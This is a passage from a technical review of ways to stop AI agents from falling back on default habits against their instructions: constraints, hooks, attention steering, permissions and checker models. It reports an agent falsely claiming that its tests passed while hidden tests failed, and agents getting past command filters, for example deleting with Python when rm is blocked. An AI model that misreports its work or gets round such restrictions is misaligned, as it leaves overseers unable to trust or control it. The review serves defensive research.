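The proof doesn't guarantee that the constraint will remove the error. Suppose the invoice agent can write dates only as a two-digit day, a two-digit month and a four-digit year. On the Chicago invoice, the wrong date 03.04.2026 fits this pattern, so the constraint changes nothing. On the invoice from March 16, the agent starts with "03." by default and then can't write 16 as the month, so it may write 03.12.2026 instead. Without the constraint, it would have written 03.16.2026, an impossible date that the ledger could have rejected. *The Constraint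 Tax* (2026) warns of this outcome in small models and calls it "wrong answer, valid schema".

In a better design, the agent would enter the day, the name of the month and the year in separate fields, and ordinary code would put them in order. The agent would then never have to choose between the two date orders.

Asking for a rigid format can also make a model worse at the task. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON. Across three reasoning tests, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points when the prompt asked for a format and 8.0 when the software also enforced it. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average. GPT-5.4 nano did well when the prompt only asked for a format, but lost 15.9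 points when the software enforced it, mostly in formats other than JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues also blame the prompt more than the constraint. In their tests of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained answers were at least as accurate as unconstrained ones when the prompt and format were the same.

### The Taboo study

In Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain closely related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian Taboo cards to compare an instruction, constrained decoding and a change to the model's internal activity. The task suits the study of capture errors because a speaker would naturally use the forbidden words. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, the models broke the rules in 66 to 75 per cent of their descriptions.

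The researchers blocked words in two ways. Before the model started writing, one method banned every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related form. The other checked each word after the model finished it and backed up whenever the word was forbidden.

For internal steering, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that people can sometimes interpret. They found the feature most active for each forbidden word and pushed the model's activity away from it. In this condition, the prompt did not list the forbidden words.

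The table shows the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules. A description also failed if it contained the target word.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning off | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words not mentioned | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompt lists the forbidden words | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
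| Words blocked as they appear | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

In the log-odds model, Gemma's log-odds of failure fell by 3.0 with the prompt, 4.8 with tokens blocked in advance, and 0.9 with steering. Steering was therefore a poor substitute for an instruction, though the study didn't test whether adding steering to an instruction would help.

Blocking worked best for Gemma and for GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B did better with the prompt alone, because blocking made it reveal the answer more often. It used the target word in 2.1 per cent of descriptions with the prompt alone, but in 7.7 and 12.4 per cent under the two kinds of blocking. With reasoning off, the figure rose from 3.1 to 17.5 per cent. The prompt did not forbid the target word, which was probably the next most natural choice once the obvious words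 were blocked. A word filter can therefore replace one bad default with another that its designer did not foresee.

Blocking in advance also removed many harmless words. One card banned the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are ordinary words meaning "for" and "the", the filter blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. Checking finished words avoided this but took more computation.

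Both interventions sometimes led to a switch out of Italian, in about 6 per cent of the constrained descriptions that people read and 45 per cent of the steered ones, which came only from Gemma. Prompted descriptions stayed in Italian.

People guessed the target from 38 per cent of constrained descriptions, 31 per cent of steered ones and 23 per cent of prompted ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking forces a model to find more precise paraphrases, while prompting makes it too cautious. These percentages come from only about 60 constrained, 30 steered and 60 prompted descriptions, so the differences could be due to chance.

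### Hooks that stop a command

A hook is ordinary code that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. It can let the call through, block it or add a message for the agent.

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) built a system that turns an instruction file into automatic checks, some of which work like hooks. If the file requires pnpm, the system puts a program called "npm" in the folder that the computer searches first. When the agent types "npm install", this program runs instead of the real npm, blocks the command and prints the rule. Other checks look for forbidden patterns in the code or for links between parts of a project that should stay separate. A language model writes the checks once, and most of them then run without a model.

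Sharma tested the system on 300 software repairs with GPT-5.2 as the agent. With only the instruction file, 67.0 per cent of the finished repairs broke no rule that the checks could detect. With the checks running, that share rose to 88.3 per cent, and the share of tasks solved rose from 53.0 to 57.3 per cent. The average task took 29 per cent longer. The remaining violations all concerned code patterns rather than commands or project structure.

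The compliance figures overstate the system's compliance because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the result. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code and judged 83 per cent to be genuine, so an agent may spend time satisfying a faulty check. Sharma deliberately interprets vague rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" also blocks two other package managers, even in parts of a project where the developer might want them.

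### Strengthening the instruction

A developer who can't block the default can instead give the instruction more weight. Rewording the instruction takes almost no effort, but the effects vary. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 coding tasks. The rule required agents to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function they added or changed. The table shows how often they did so throughout a session.

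| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The "if" wording did worse than the direct wording in the three agents where wording made a clear difference. This is surprising because if-then plans help people. But the direct wording also named the situation and the action, so the experiment tested phrasing more than the idea behind such plans. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence for each style, and some of the difference may come from those particular sentences.

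Attention steering gives an instruction more weight inside the model. Each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add a constant B to the instruction's attention scores, which multiplies its weight by e^B before the model calculates the shares. If the instruction had 5 per cent of the attention, a multiplier of 19 would raise it to 50 per cent, because its weight would become 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, equal to that of everything else. But the share left for the user's question and other text would fall from 95 to 50 per cent.

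On Llama-3-8B, Guardieiro and colleagues' method raised success from 86 to 93 per cent on instructions to adopt a persona and from 69 to 88 per cent on instructions to express an emotion, but made no difference to question answering. The method's strength has to suit the task, so they tuned it on separate examples.

Too much attention to the instruction can make a model neglect the question. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) designed a method that adjusts the instruction's share of attention as the model writes, and report better compliance without a loss of performance. When Guardieiro's group tested it, success on emotions rose to 93 per cent but fell to 79 per cent on personas. At a strong setting, a model asked to define art in a sad tone described its sadness without defining art.

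Attention steering needs access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely provide. It can also be slow, with one older method adding about 1 second per answer. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) cut this delay to 0.03 seconds by changing the internal representation of the highlighted words before the model computes attention. They report better results than earlier methods on prompts that contradict learned facts, a task that is closer to a capture error than adopting a persona is.

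Training could weaken the default itself. A developer would collect tasks in which an instruction opposes a convention, reward answers that follow the instruction, and mix in ordinary tasks so that the model doesn't learn to break conventions unprompted. *Inverse IFEval* doesn't train a model, but its benchmark can measure the result. On its instructions to get a set number of easy questions wrong, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0 per cent and o3-mini scored 94 per cent. The default is therefore not inevitable, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit any one kind of training.

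A proper experiment would train one model on some of the benchmark's eight kinds of instruction and test it on the rest. If the model improved only on the kinds it was trained on, that would suggest it had learned new habits without getting better at following instructions. Training also costs far more than a hook, and the developer may have to repeat it for each new model.

### Lapses: keeping the rule in the context

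None of these ways of strengthening an instruction can help if the instruction is no longer in the agent's context. If compaction removes a rule, the first remedy is to attach a separate list of constraints after each summary, which worked well in the experiments described earlier. A hook can also restate a rule during the work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) recommends this for long sessions, because compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. Each reminder takes up context, so it makes sense to attach it only to the relevant action.

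A judge model can check a summary for missing information before the agent starts relying on it. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps working from its full history while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. The judge checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans those steps relied on, and the system repairs the summary if any are missing.

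Running the two processes side by side with a judge raised the share of coding tasks that the agents solved by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points. In one setting, Qwen3.5-9B's share rose from 22.0 to 30.8 per cent. The gain came from the judge's check, since running the processes side by side without the judge saved time but hardly improved accuracy.

The method can miss rules that an agent won't need for a while. If the agent next installs a package forty steps later, its next three steps may not involve the pnpm rule, and the judge could approve a summary that leaves it out. The separate list is safer for such rules.

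### Reasoned departures: permissions and reversible actions

If an agent uses npm because pnpm isn't installed, installing pnpm removes that reason. If the rule should hold even when the agent has a reason to break it, the developer can say so, but an instruction may not be enough when following the rule means giving up the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* found that quoting a disclosure rule in the prompt got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to disclose its use in 77 per cent of runs, but when the quoted rule required agents to refuse the work, no agent complied in more than 10 per cent of runs.

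A permission enforced outside the model works whether or not the model follows its instructions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) placed a filter between coding agents and a simulated online service. Agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps behind the filter, which blocked all 11 requests. Without the filter, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused 3 of them. Because of a script error, every run with a rules file also had the filter, so the study can't compare the filter with the file alone.

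Permissions fail when they restrict a particular tool or command but leave other ways to get the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a shell command bypassed a restriction on one of the harness's own tools, and 52 in which a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. Blocking the delete command `rm`, for example, doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't help if the user has turned on automatic approval, as in 80 reports.

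The YoloFS system applies permissions to files, whatever command the agent uses. It also holds every change in a temporary layer until the user accepts it, and shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less. Undoing can't help once an agent has read a password, so the system asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

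### Conflicts: removing the contradiction

Adding rules can create a new conflict. Dhuri also measured how a 278-word rules file affected ordinary coding tasks. One rule required agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a system from processing the same request twice. Another required them to do exactly what the task specified, which did not include these keys.

Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. It scored 100 per cent with a neutral file of the same length, so the rules caused the drop, not the extra text. Dhuri's tests counted following the task as correct, so someone who wanted the keys would have scored the agents differently.

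The best remedy is to delete one of the two conflicting rules or limit it to certain tasks. If both must stay, a written priority rule can settle the conflict, though weaker models don't always follow it.

### Automatic tests and checking models

An automatic test of the finished work can catch an error whatever its cause, as long as the rule can be written as code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) collected 6,552 explicit instructions from the instruction files of 268 software projects and turned 62.9 per cent of them into working tests. Average compliance was 59.8 per cent among the 2,053 that could be checked against real changes made by agents. Agents tended to follow an instruction either every time or never, so a few tests may show which rules need attention.

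Someone other than the agent should write the tests. In 11 of its 36 steps under the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests failed. The tests Codex CLI had added did pass, because they reflected its own reading of the task.

For rules that code can't express, a developer can use a second model as a checker. Sharma had Claude Opus 4.5 review each repair for up to five rounds and reports that only 50.3 per cent of repairs then complied, fewer than with no reviewer. That result is doubtful because the paper gives the same figures for these repairs (151 without violations and an average of 1.01 violations each) whether the automatic checks or the reviewer scored them, although the two methods gave very different results for the other repairs. The 50.3 per cent may therefore be the reviewer's own score. If so,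 the reviewer's comments raised compliance, as scored by the reviewer, from 29.2 to 50.3 per cent.

Even a rare error matters over a long job. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If a checker catches 90 per cent of failures and the agent corrects them, the rate per step falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one failure falls to

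1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The checker does much less if it shares the agent's default. Suppose that 80 per cent of the failures come from a shared habit, such as writing the month first, and the checker catches only 10 per cent of those. It still catches 90 per cent of the rest. The rate per step is then

0.01 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0074,

and the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps is 31 per cent. The check costs as much as before but prevents only about a quarter of the failures.

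The agent's own steps may not be independent either. Suppose one job in 50 consists entirely of American invoices, and the agent gets half of those dates wrong but makes no other errors. Its average failure rate is still 1 per cent per step, but only 2 per cent of jobs contain any failures, and those jobs have about 25 each.

False alarms also accumulate. A checker that wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct steps will raise at least one false alarm in 64 per cent of 50-step jobs.

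Chen and colleagues varied the model that judged their summaries. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, results improved by 6.4 to 8.8 points when the same model was the judge, and by 4.8 to 9.8 points when the judge was Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family. These results are weak evidence about shared defaults, because the judge doesn't have to resist a habit to compare a summary with a few later steps.

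A developer can measure the problem by giving the checker finished entries that contain the default error and counting how many it approves. The wording of the request may also matter. A checker with the same default could arrive at the same wrong date if asked to work out the answer afresh, although people check best this way. It may do better with a narrow question such as "Is the day first in this entry?", because an agent that makes a capture error can usually restate the rule correctly. Ordinary code should do the comparison where possible.

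### Verifying that the remedy works

The investigator should first rerun the matched pairs from the diagnosis with the countermeasure in place and everything else unchanged. Thirty runs are enough to see a large improvement but not to show that an error has gone. An agent with no errors in 30 runs could still have a true error rate of nearly 10 per cent, and it takes about 300 runs without an error to lower that upper limit to 1 per cent. The pairs should also include a case where the default is right, such as a ledger that requires month-first dates, in case the countermeasure has only replaced the default with the opposite habit.

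The next test uses ordinary tasks and scores the quality of the work as well as compliance with the rule. Suppose 5 invoices in 100 are American, and a remedy cuts the error rate on them from 70 to 10 per cent. That prevents 3 errors. If the remedy also raises the error rate on the other 95 from 1 to 5 per cent, it adds 3.8 errors and so increases the total. Dhuri's rules file would have looked harmless if he had tested only the agents that ignored the rule about keys.

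The last test is a session as long as the agent's real work, with at least one compaction and the difficult case placed near the end. Some countermeasures weaken as the context grows. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) tested internal steering that made models put their answers in quotation marks. One method worked in contexts up to 2,000 tokens, but compliance fell by more than half at 16,000. A hook that runs before every command shouldn't weaken this way, but the test will show whether the agent eventually finds a way around it.

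### How the human predictions compare with model results

The table compares the predictions from human error with the results of model experiments. "Supported" means that at least one experiment agrees with the prediction, even if the evidence is indirect.

| Prediction from human error | Result in models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions prevent nearly all the errors they cover | The filter in Dhuri's study blocked all 11 forbidden requests, and no command violations remained in Sharma's | Supported |
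| Making similar situations look different reduces capture errors | Renaming two misleading parameters cut Gemma's errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30 | Supported |
| A cue at the moment of action greatly reduces lapses and moderately reduces capture errors | Restating lost rules after compaction raised compliance from 32 to 99.7 per cent | Supported for lapses, untested for confirmed capture errors |
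| A constant reminder does little | No experiment compared constant reminders with well-timed ones | Untested |
| A pause helps only if the model does extra work in it | Reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's Taboo score from 72 to 97 per cent but halved Qwen3-235B's score on altered puzzles | Supported on some tasks, contradicted on others |
| An if-then plan that names the right action helps | "If" wording did worse than direct wording in three of the four agents that Tsuchida and colleagues tested | Contradicted for the wording, untested for the underlying idea |
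| Only forbidding the habit does nothing or makes it worse | Listing the forbidden words cut Gemma's exact use of them from 52 to 3 per cent of Taboo descriptions | Contradicted |
| Checklists mainly prevent lapses | No experiment tested an agent that worked through a checklist | Untested |
| A checker helps much less if it shares the agent's weaknesses | Chen and colleagues found little difference between judges, but on a task that did not involve a shared default | Untested |
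| Urging care does little against capture errors | The best hint to follow the conditions as given removed about 18 per cent of Qwen3-32B's errors on altered AIME problems | Supported |
| Clarifying the rule corrects mistakes but does little for capture errors | One sentence about outdated documentation switched coding agents from following the file to following the code | Supported for mistakes, untested for capture errors |
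| More practice at the usual task strengthens capture errors | Models that recalled a riddle better did worse on its altered version | Supported, by a correlation only |
| Reversible actions limit the harm if someone notices in time | Agents undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks in the study by Zhong and colleagues | Supported |
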